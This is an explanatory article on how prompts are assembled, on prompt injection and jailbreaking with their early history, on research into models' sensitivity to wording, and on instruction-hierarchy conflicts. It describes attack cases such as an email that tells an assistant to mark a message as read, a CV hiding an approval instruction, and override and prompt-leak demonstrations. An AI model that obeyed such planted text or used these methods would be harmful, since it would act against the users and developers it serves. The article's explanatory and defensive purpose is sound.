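# How prompt design shapes the behaviour of language models, and what it shows about prompt injection

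## What is a prompt, and what is prompt injection?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It calculates what is likely to come next, adds a small piece, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the application developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents, web pages or emails the application has fetched.

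Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this mixing. Text from a less trusted source, such as a web page, makes the model act against the instructions of a more trusted one, such as the person it is working for. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, ranks prompt injection first on its list for applications built on language models. David C notes this ranking in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

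### From text to tokens

Models handle text in units called tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare ones split into several. In *The difference between tokens and words*, Cook (2025) gives the example of "flugelhorn", which splits into four tokens (fl, ug, el, horn), although "trumpet" is only one. Spaces and capitals also change the tokens. In Cook's example, "world" in the middle of a sentence is token number 1917, and "World" at the start is number 10343. So two prompts that look the same to a reader can be different inputs to the model, which receives only the numbers.

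From those numbers the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a candidate for the next position. Software picks one (usually one of the likeliest), appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that stands for "stop". If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer $y$ is

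$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

A developer's rule and a stranger's email both go into the same $x$, and nothing in the formula separates them. The model can handle them differently only if it learned to do so in training.

The sequence also has a maximum length, the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to a working memory. Anthropic's larger windows hold a million tokens, which is very roughly 750,000 words by OpenAI's rule of thumb. A model keeps nothing from one request to the next except what software puts back into the prompt, so a chat application resends the earlier turns every time, and the prompt grows as the conversation goes on. A hostile passage that enters the prompt early in a long task is therefore normally still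 there many steps later.

### How an application assembles a prompt

A model processes a chat as one sequence of tokens, although it looks like an exchange of messages. Developers first train the model on a huge body of ordinary text, then on conversations in which special tokens mark where each message begins and whose it is. These tokens, called role tags, label a stretch of the prompt as coming from the system, the developer, the user, the assistant (the model itself) or a tool.

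Hugging Face hosts many openly available models, and its guide for programmers, *Chat templates*, describes the conversion. The application keeps the chat as a list of messages, each with a role and content, and a template turns the list into a single sequence that includes the markers. The markers differ from model to model, even between two models trained from the same starting point, and a model performs drastically worse with the wrong ones.

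The guide also says that if the application leaves off the last marker, which opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. An answer is the kind of text that tends to follow that marker in the training data.

Suppose someone asks an email assistant which of today's messages are urgent, and the assistant fetches the inbox. One message is a marketing email that contains an instruction for any AI that reads it to mark a certain important message as read. The table shows how the assembled prompt might then look, in the format that OpenAI (2025) documented for gpt-oss, its family of openly downloadable models.

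| Position | Role tag | Who supplies the text | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System | The application, in the model maker's format | The model's identity, today's date, how much reasoning to do |
| 2 | Developer | The company that built the email assistant | Standing instructions, and a list of tools such as "read inbox" and "mark as read" |
| 3 | User | The person with the inbox | The request for urgent messages |
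| 4 | Assistant | The model, a moment earlier | Its reasoning, and a call to the inbox tool |
| 5 | Tool | Everyone who wrote to that person today | The messages, with the marketing email and its instruction among them |
| 6 | Assistant | Nobody yet | An opening marker, after which the model continues |

The rows are only there to help the reader. The model receives an unbroken sequence of numbers, in which 200006 marks the start of a message and 200007 marks the end. Most people use "system prompt" to mean the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation, but this format puts those under the developer tag, as OpenAI points out.

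Row 5 is the injection point, the place in the prompt where an outsider can put text. In this case the outsider needs only an email address to send to.

The model cannot open an inbox by itself, so it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and specifies what to do with it. The application then stops the model, runs the tool, pastes the output into the prompt under a tool tag, and runs the model again on the whole sequence. An agent is a model that works in repeated steps like these and can act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* similarly defines agents as language models that use tools to carry out multistep tasks from general instructions.

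The loop makes injection more than a nuisance. If the model follows the instructions in the marketing email, it next writes a call to the "mark as read" tool. The application has no obvious reason to refuse, since the developer supplied the tool for this kind of action. The important message is then marked as read, and its owner may never look at it. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports remarks by Ariel Fogel, a researcher who contributes to OWASP, at a security conference in June 2026. Fogel said that a successful injection once produced a bad answer but can now start a chain of real actions.

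Role tags are supposed to prevent this. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes what each tag should convey. A user tag marks text as external, possibly hostile, and in need of a response. An assistant tag marks the model's own earlier output, which it can trust and continue. Models that write out their reasoning before answering have another tag for this chain of thought, and they should act on its conclusions. A tool tag marks outside content that the model should use without following any instructions in it. The tags therefore indicate authority as well as authorship. Under what developers call the instruction hierarchy, system instructions outrank the developer's, which outrank the user's, which outrank tool output. Ye and colleagues argue that models often go by how a passage sounds instead of by its tag, a failure they call role confusion.

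### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Up to three parties put text into a typical application. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) lists them as the builder who writes the instructions, the user, and the third parties whose material arrives through web searches and other tools. Attacks come from conflicts between these parties.

In a direct injection, the person using the application types the hostile text. For example, a user might get a translation service to do something other than translate, or get a chatbot to reveal a system prompt that its developer wanted to keep private. The victim is usually the company behind the application.

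In an indirect injection, a third party places the text in content that the model reads while working for someone else. The marketing email is one example. David C describes another, in which a recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job description and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate never accesses the recruiter's system directly, and the recruiter is harmed despite using it normally.

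The role tag does not determine which kind of attack it is. If the recruiter pastes the CV into the chat by hand, the candidate's line arrives under a user tag, even though the candidate wrote it and the recruiter does not know it is there. Developers create the same situation when they insert a stranger's document into a template such as "summarise the following text". Wallace and colleagues warn that this layout is vulnerable to injections, and recommend keeping the task in the system message and the outside text in a separate message.

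Jailbreaking, unlike prompt injection, means getting a model to break the safety rules its maker trained into it. A person who talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon has jailbroken it, even if no developer wrote instructions for that chatbot. Wallace and colleagues observe that jailbreaks often do not conflict with anything earlier in the prompt, because the rules they try to get around come from training.

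Conversely, many injections ask for harmless actions that safety training would not forbid, such as marking an email as read or approving a CV. These requests are attacks because of who makes them, so a model could refuse every dangerous request and still be easy to inject.

Sources disagree about whether jailbreaking counts as prompt injection. The developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it for jailbreaking and wrote a post explaining the difference (Willison, 2024). He counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, he criticised an earlier report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for misclassifying jailbreaks as direct injection. NIST's current glossary entry, *prompt injection*, is close to his view because it defines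 the attack by the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party.

Other sources define prompt injection more broadly or more narrowly. The essay on Schneier's site includes cases where a user talks a chatbot past its safety guardrails. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for cases where a third party misleads the model, which it compares to phishing. This definition excludes direct injection. Ye and colleagues fall between the two, counting a jailbreak as an injection when the user's text imitates a source with more authority, for example by posing as a system prompt.

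The distinction between jailbreaks and indirect injections matters because people publish measurements under these names. An attack success rate that mixes the two partly measures a model's willingness to produce harmful content and partly measures whose instructions it follows. A developer who wants to know whether an email assistant is safe needs a separate figure for the second.

### The early history

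On 11 September 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, Riley Goodside posted the demonstrations that gave prompt injection its name. Goodside was known for his experiments with prompts, and he made these examples with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. The prompt asked for a translation from English into French. The text contained an instruction to output a particular silly sentence instead, and GPT-3 did so. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model and that it must ignore them, but GPT-3 still output the silly sentence.

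The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name and argued that this was a security hole, because companies were already selling software that added a customer's text to a prewritten prompt. He showed that the same trick could make the model print the prewritten prompt. On 15 September a recruitment startup launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work, and users quickly used prompt injection to make it repeat nonsense, disclose its instructions and threaten the US president. The following day Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that he knew how to beat the classic attacks on web software but had no idea how to beat this one reliably.

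Academic work followed in November. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) built a framework for composing attacks on GPT-3 and studied two possible aims: goal hijacking, where the model performs the attacker's task instead of its own, and prompt leaking, where it reveals its instructions. They reported that simple handmade inputs were enough for both, and concluded that even low-skilled attackers posed a risk.

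In all of these cases the attacker was the person typing. Wallace and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues (2023) with describing indirect injection, in which someone else plants text where a model is likely to retrieve it. Greshake and colleagues' attacks worked against Bing's chat feature, which ran on GPT-4, and against code-completion tools. They also described what such attacks might achieve, from data theft to injections that spread between systems like a worm. Direct injection mostly lets users misuse a service they can already access, while indirect injection lets strangers attack those users. Indirect injection has become more important as developers have connected more tools to models.

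### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases, and SQL injection is an attack on programs that build those commands carelessly. Suppose a website looks up a user by inserting whatever name the visitor typed into the middle of a command. A visitor who types punctuation that ends the name early, followed by a command of their own, can make the database run that command too, and perhaps delete the table of users. Text that should have been data becomes an instruction, much as it did in Goodside's translation prompt.

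Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as the placeholder's value. The database can never interpret that value as a command, whatever it contains. In 2022 Willison hoped for a language model that would similarly take its instructions in one field and its data in another.

OpenAI already had a version of GPT-3 that accepted an instruction and an input separately, but injections placed in the input still worked. Presumably the two fields existed only in the programming interface and became a single sequence before the model processed them. By April 2023, Willison had added a note to his post saying that parameterised prompts looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current design of language models.

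The NCSC changed its mind in a similar way. It had once suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). Two years later David C called the comparison dangerous, because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equivalent fix. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers have a boundary to enforce, whereas a model handles everything in its prompt the same way, to predict the next token. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

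This description of the mechanism is correct, but trained models still treat instructions and data differently most of the time. That is why an email assistant can summarise an inbox full of requests without acting on them. Training can teach a model to handle text differently depending on its role tag. Because the separation is learned, it is a matter of degree.

*Prompt injection is not about segmentation*, from pnote.eu, describes a small experiment in which the author asked a model to check the grammar of a quoted message. The message contained a request for a joke about pirates, and the model told the joke. When the author showed a model the same input and asked which part was the user's instruction and which part was the data, it answered correctly. This single informal trial doesn't show how often such failures occur, but it suggests that a model can identify the user's instruction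 and still fail to follow it.

A parameterised query holds for every possible input because of how the database processes inputs, whereas a learned boundary holds for the inputs it has been tested on and probably for similar ones. An attacker can look for an input unlike any of these. According to the essay on Schneier's site, nobody knows whether a model that takes trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel can ever be immune to prompt injection.

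David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", security engineers' term for a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. The email assistant fits this description because it has access to its user's inbox, and a marketing company that writes to the user does not. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy in ordinary software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises people to consider not using one in a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

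## How much do wording, format and order change a model's output?

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when someone alters a prompt without changing its meaning. It matters for prompt injection because a boundary the model has learned can hold for one phrasing and fail for another. Most of the research involves no attacker, though. Researchers change something that shouldn't matter in ordinary exam questions and count how many answers change.

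Early studies found that small changes to a prompt could greatly change a model's accuracy. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues published FormatSpread, a method that varies only details such as spacing, capital letters and separators, and measures the gap in accuracy between the best and worst format. The largest gap they found was 76 percentage points, though this was an extreme case. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that the wording changed how the models ranked. Larger models did not seem to be less sensitive. Cao and colleagues (2024) found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompt for Llama-2-70B-chat, whose scores varied slightly more than those of the 7B version. (B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.) The models in these studies are now old. Sadrieh (2026) reviews all three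 studies in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam.

### Measuring sensitivity

Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 100 questions under two wordings. It gets questions 1 to 70 right under the first wording and questions 31 to 100 right under the second. Accuracy is 70% both times, so the spread (best accuracy minus worst) is zero, even though 30 answers went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right.

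PromptSensiScore, a measure from Zhuo and colleagues (2024), catches this. It takes every pair of wordings and computes the share of questions that the model gets right under one and wrong under the other, which is 0.6 here. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, split up the variance instead. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the wording. Then

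$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

The first term measures how much questions differ in difficulty once you average over wordings. The second measures how much the result on a single question depends on the wording. In the example, the terms are 0.06 and 0.15, so wording accounts for 71% of the variance even though the average score did not change.

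### Paraphrase

Romanou and colleagues altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions on subjects from history to physics. They used GPT-4o to paraphrase each question in three ways: by swapping words, by changing the syntax, and freely. For comparison, they also introduced typos and odd spacing, padded the prompt with characters such as quotation marks, and added material such as personas or emotional phrases. The table gives the largest loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from any one change of each type, averaged over the six benchmarks.

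| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing lowered scores the least for every model here except GPT-5, while typos lowered even the strongest models' scores by several points. Romanou and colleagues warn that a language model's paraphrases may be easier to read than the originals, because they standardise the language. Rewordings by people might therefore lower scores more.

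Smaller studies found larger losses. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two 7B models scored 6 to 10 points lower on school science questions when the questions were paraphrased. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found that most models scored lower on paraphrased questions than on the originals.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) gives evidence that memorisation of the published questions does not fully explain the loss. Models often failed the original question but got the paraphrase right, which memorisation would not produce. If memorisation were the full explanation, the loss would reflect it more than sensitivity to wording.

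Some rewordings also change a prompt's emphasis. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave three small models the same pair of sentences with prompts that stressed agreement, contradiction or uncertainty between them. They varied the emphasis in a similar way for fact-checking and multi-step questions, and they report measurable changes in the models' judgements and choice of evidence. This goes beyond prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, since the instructions no longer mean quite the same thing. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a developer who rewrites a system prompt for clarity may shift its emphasis without noticing.

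### Separators and layout

A prompt often includes a few worked examples before the real question, and these need a separator between them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 different characters as the separator, including the comma, the hash sign and the newline, while keeping the examples and questions the same. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. The gap for Llama 3.1 70B was 16 points, only slightly smaller than for the 8B model. Su and colleagues could put any of the models they ranked in first place by choosing the right character.

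GPT-4o had the largest gap, 46 points. It scored 79% with "@" as the separator and 33% with "?", where guessing would score 25%. Its average over all 30 characters was 69%, so most separators worked reasonably well and "?" was unusually bad. The gap between best and worst can only widen as more options are tried, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a typical choice. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the gaps for the four open models were only 2 to 10 points.

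Su and colleagues used a simple lookup task to investigate why the separator matters. The model must find a key among the examples and return its value. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Attention is the part of the model that weighs earlier tokens when computing the next one, and using a newline instead of a space raised the model's attention score for the correct key by 25%. So the separator seems to affect which parts of the prompt the model uses.

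Telling the model what the separator is partly fixes the problem. One added line raised Llama 3.1 70B's average on a test of common sense from 52% to 78%.

The order of a prompt's parts can matter more than its wording. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) tested six prompt templates for answering questions from supplied documents. Performance stayed fairly stable when mainly the wording changed, but dropped more when the question came before the documents.

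### The order of examples

Zhao and colleagues reported in 2021 that reordering the worked examples in a prompt could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. Researchers still focused mostly on choosing good examples, assuming that order mattered less. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 14 open models of up to 27B parameters and on GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5.

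For each task they built ten sets of examples and put each set into ten different orders. They then measured accuracy on the same 500 test questions for all 100 combinations. If $a_{i,j}$ is the accuracy with set $i$ in order $j$, then

$$\text{order sensitivity} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \operatorname{std}(a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,10})$$

where std is the standard deviation. Selection sensitivity is the same calculation the other way round, holding the order fixed and varying the set.

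Averaged over models and tasks, order sensitivity was 0.0197 and selection sensitivity 0.0225, so shuffling the examples mattered almost as much as replacing them. For GPT-5 nano, shuffling mattered more (0.0234 against 0.0198). Both effects were modest. A standard deviation of 0.02 is about ten answers in 500, and ten random orders would typically span about six percentage points, much less than Zhao and colleagues saw in GPT-3.

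A developer can find a good order for the examples by trial. For classification tasks, testing 16 to 32 random orders on separate questions achieved over 98% of the accuracy of the best order among those tried. But the best order for one set of maths problems did no better than average on another set, so there is no general rule to recommend. These results are for examples that agree with each other. When instructions in a prompt conflict, order can also affect which of them the model follows.

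### Position in a long prompt

Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that models used information well when it was near the beginning or end of a long prompt, and less well when it was in the middle. They called this effect "lost in the middle".

In at least one test, recent models still did worse when the information they needed was near the middle of a long text. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a "decision model" that chooses from a fixed set of outputs. The sentence needed for each answer was hidden in a text of about 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. The researchers divided the text into five equal parts and compared accuracy by the sentence's position. All three models were least accurate when it was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy fell to 80.4%. Accuracy also fell as the text got longer. The researchers sorted existing questions by position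 instead of moving the same sentence around, so the questions in the middle group may have differed in other ways. Still, coincidence is less likely because all three models showed the same pattern.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found no such dip in Claude. The model had to look up a drug, a target and a test in a long list of records, and position made no difference with up to 97.5% of the context window in use. The paper suggests that records with unique identifiers are easier to retrieve than passages on a topic. This seems plausible, because a unique identifier gives the model something exact to match. If so, the effect of position depends on the task, and a model won't necessarily overlook a passage buried in a long document.

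### A mathematical account

The experiments so far measure sensitivity but don't explain it. Liu and Chu (2026) try to explain it in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* by treating the model as a function. Each layer of a model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and the final layer's hidden state determines the probability of the next token. Two prompts with the same meaning produce two hidden states, $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$.

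A first-order Taylor expansion estimates how much a function changes between two nearby points by multiplying its slope by the distance. Here it gives

$$\log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_1) - \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0) \approx \nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)^{\top} \Delta\mathbf{h}$$

In this formula $y$ is a candidate for the next token, usually the correct answer, and $\pi(y \mid \mathbf{h})$ is the probability the model gives it. $\Delta\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0$ is the difference between the hidden states. The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log \pi$ is the slope, a list of how fast the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. The product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so, up to the error of the approximation,

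$$|\Delta \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h})| \le \|\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)\| \cdot \|\Delta\mathbf{h}\|$$

If the right-hand side is small, the two wordings must give the answer nearly the same probability. It could be small because the slope is gentle or because the hidden states are close together.

Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models of up to 4B parameters, using 12 templates for each question. They had expected similar inputs to move closer together inside the network, as photographs of the same kind of object do through much of an image classifier. In language models, they moved further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The slope became gentler across the layers, but not enough to offset the growing distance, so the bound rose. Typos generally pushed the hidden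 states further apart than paraphrases did, which fits Romanou and colleagues' results. Liu and Chu think typos have a larger effect because they break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens.

They also overwrote one prompt's hidden state with the other's partway through the computation. Without this change, the log probability that Qwen1.5 4B gave the right answer on science questions differed between the two wordings by 2.49 on average, so one wording typically made the right answer about 12 times as likely as the other did. Overwriting the state three-quarters of the way through reduced the difference to 0.73, or a factor of about two.

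This account explains why equivalent prompts can produce different answers, since nothing in these models forces their hidden states to be similar. It doesn't predict when the answers will differ, because an upper bound only limits the change, and a model with a high bound can still answer consistently. The expansion is also accurate only for nearby points, and it's not obvious that states 70 units apart are close enough. The intervention is weaker evidence than it looks, because giving one prompt the other's internal state will almost certainly make the outputs more alike. The account also covers only a single next token and doesn't explain why training makes the hidden states of equivalent prompts differ.

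### Are newer models less sensitive?

Several results suggest that models are becoming less sensitive to wording. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) gave models that read both images and text the same clinical task in four equivalent wordings. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 scored 0.964 and 0.947 for agreement across the wordings, which the paper calls near-perfect. Weaker models scored much lower even on a simpler version of the task, with LLaVA 1.5 at 0.391 and Janus-Pro at 0.046.

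*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models what they would attend to first in situations such as a watercolour and a dog in a raincoat both out in the rain. Across 262 paraphrased prompts, the researchers detected no reliable shift in how often the models put the living thing first. They add that this does not rule out an effect from arbitrary rewording.

Scoring methods may also have inflated the older figures. Many benchmarks compare the probabilities a model gives to the listed options and take the highest, or search its output for an exact string, so a correct answer in an unexpected form gets no credit. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers both in the usual way and with a second language model as judge. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across templates was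 0.28 with the usual scoring and 0.005 with the judge. With the judge, the rankings of four open models were also more consistent, with an average correlation between templates of 0.92 instead of 0.30. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models.

Their own data don't fully support this. As a check, people marked the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates. Whether the answer was right depended on the template for 27% of the questions overall, and for 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The model was presumably close to guessing on some of these. Much of the variation in average scores was therefore an artefact, but many individual answers did change, as in the example of the 100 questions.

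Brittlebench is the main evidence that sensitivity persists in strong models. It mostly changes the question rather than the form of the answer, so the objection about scoring is weaker here. By its measure, wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These shares are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once and could not separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness in the output.

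GPT-5 looks steady in the clinical study but sensitive in Brittlebench. The minimal reasoning setting may partly explain the difference, although reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly. When Romanou and colleagues let that model write out a chain of thought, its average loss from typos, missing words and extra spaces fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

Strong models' average scores have probably become steadier when a prompt is reworded without introducing errors. There is less evidence of progress on prompts with typos, or in the consistency of individual answers. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have since been superseded, so newer models may do better.

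### Training for insensitivity

The obvious way to make a model less sensitive to wording is to train it on many wordings of each task. Sadrieh trained four models this way (one with 0.6B parameters, one with 1B and two with 8B) and tested them on 11 datasets not used in training.

Training adjusts each parameter in the direction that would improve the answer. Sadrieh found that different wordings of the same example often lead to opposite adjustments. For 57% of the parameters in the 1B Llama model, at least one wording would raise the value while another would lower it. Ordinary training averages these adjustments, and about a fifth of their strength cancels out. Sadrieh's main method, Prompt-TIES, discards the weakest fifth of the adjustments for each wording. For each parameter, it then finds the direction with the greater total adjustment and averages only the adjustments in that direction.

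On the two small models, this method and a close variant roughly halved the variance across wordings for individual questions, but the 1B model lost some accuracy. Sadrieh counted only questions that a model could answer under at least one wording, because a model that always fails is also consistent. The advantage disappeared on the 8B models. Sadrieh suspects this is because they were trained with LoRA, which saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model. Even where the method worked, it barely narrowed the overall gap between the best and worst templates. Across all the training methods, that gap was 34% to 57% of average performance, depending on the model.

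A model's answers can also be consistent but wrong. Sadrieh inspected six difficult examples by hand. The model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

Su and colleagues tried a simpler version of the idea by fine-tuning a 3B Llama model on data with randomly varied separators, but the model remained as sensitive to separators as before. They suspect this was because the training data contained no prompts with worked examples. Such training may only help with variations that resemble those in the training data.

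### Testing with more than one wording

Sadrieh's results suggest that how well a wording works depends on the question it is used with. On average, 54% of the gap between the best and worst wording for a question came from the particular combination of wording and question, rather than from some wordings being better or worse overall. Developers therefore can't simply avoid bad wordings, and a prompt that does well on a benchmark can still be the wrong one for the next input.

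A test that uses one wording covers only one of many possible wordings. If a model fails on some input under one in ten reasonable wordings, a tester who tries one at random has a 90% chance of missing the failure. With ten random wordings the chance is still 35%, and it takes 29 to bring it below 5%.

Comparisons between models are fragile for the same reason. Romanou and colleagues found that a single type of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Many of those alterations could be swaps between adjacent models with similar scores, but these would still matter to a buyer choosing between two such models.

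Testers can account for sensitivity to wording by trying several wordings and reporting the worst result along with the average. They should also run each wording more than once, so that they don't mistake random variation for an effect of the wording. In security testing the worst result matters most, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until the model complies. A model that ignores one wording of a planted instruction may still follow another.

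## When instructions conflict, which one does a model follow?

A planted instruction competes with the instructions already in the prompt. To find out which ones models follow, researchers mostly use harmless conflicts, such as one instruction to write in capital letters and another to write in lower case.

### The hierarchy as a rule

Under the instruction hierarchy, a model should follow an instruction unless it conflicts with one from a higher-ranked source. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes the conversation history as a source, along with the system, the user and tool output, and ranks it between the user's message and tool output.

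*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example in which nothing is at stake. An agent has to write the data a web service returns about an account, and five sources each specify a different style for the field names.

| Source | Message it arrives in | Style it demands | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's policy | System | camelCase | accountId |
| The code repository's configuration | System | PascalCase | AccountId |
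| The user | User | kebab-case | account-id |
| The result of a tool call | Tool | SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE | ACCOUNT_ID |
| A note the agent saved earlier | User | snake_case | account_id |

Under the rule, the user's request takes priority over the tool result, and the system message takes priority over both the user's request and the saved note. That leaves camelCase and PascalCase, one from the operator's policy and the other from the repository's configuration. Both are in the system message, so they have equal rank and the rule doesn't determine which to follow. When Laddha and colleagues ran this example on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it followed the tool result and wrote the names in capitals.

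The rank of the saved note is also unclear. It arrives in a user message, so its role tag gives it the user's rank, but the user didn't write it, which suggests a lower one.

Tool output doesn't always have the lowest priority. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) point out in *IH-BENCHMARK* that a system prompt can tell an assistant to obey a particular tool, such as one that checks whether the user has permission for a request. The tool's authority then comes from the system prompt, so a document that merely claims authority doesn't gain any by arriving through a tool.

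### Early tests of the hierarchy

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether six models prioritise the system message over the user's message when the two conflict. They took 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, and six pairs of contradictory constraints that a program can check, such as at least ten sentences against fewer than five. They put one constraint in the system message and the other in the user's message with the task. They also tested each pair with the constraints swapped, so that a tendency to write short answers, for example, would not be mistaken for obedience to the system message. This made 1,200 prompts, and they also wrote a longer, more realistic version of each.

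Given only one constraint, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the system's constraint conflicted with the user's, they followed the system's in 10% (Qwen) to 46% (GPT-4o mini) of responses on average. The rate was 41% for the larger GPT-4o and 30% for Claude. Some of the other responses counted as following neither constraint, such as those in both English and French. Telling GPT-4o that it must always follow the system's constraint raised its rate on the simple prompts from 47% to 64%, still well below its 91% without a conflict.

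Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models at all four levels of their hierarchy, with 3,538 examples from nine tasks. A model can fail such a test because it ignores the hierarchy or because it is bad at the task. To tell these causes apart, they ran each task with all the instructions in a single user message, then with compatible instructions spread over several levels, and finally with a lower-ranked instruction that contradicted a higher-ranked one. The table gives average scores out of 100.

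| Model | Single message | Levels agree | Levels conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

Putting compatible instructions in different places lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 13 points, but conflict caused most of the loss for every model. GPT-4o probably did best because OpenAI had trained it on the hierarchy. Its results still varied a lot by task. A conflicting instruction lowered its score from 100 to 99.7 on a classification task and from 78.0 to 38.3 on text generation. When the researchers added an outsider's instruction to a tool's output, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.0 to 62.5 and GPT-4o mini's from 79 to zero.

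The scoring is strict, since a reply loses credit if it carries out both instructions or asks which one to follow. Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures don't describe current models.

Claims of authority can influence a model more than the system role does. Laddha and colleagues report this result from Geng and colleagues' experiments, which used social framings inside a single user message, such as a statement that the CEO requires something. This is worrying because anyone can claim to speak for a CEO, whereas only the application can write a system message. Laddha and colleagues also cite a 2026 trivia experiment by Kumar and Chopra, in which adding a note that a "verified source" backed a wrong answer reversed 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models.

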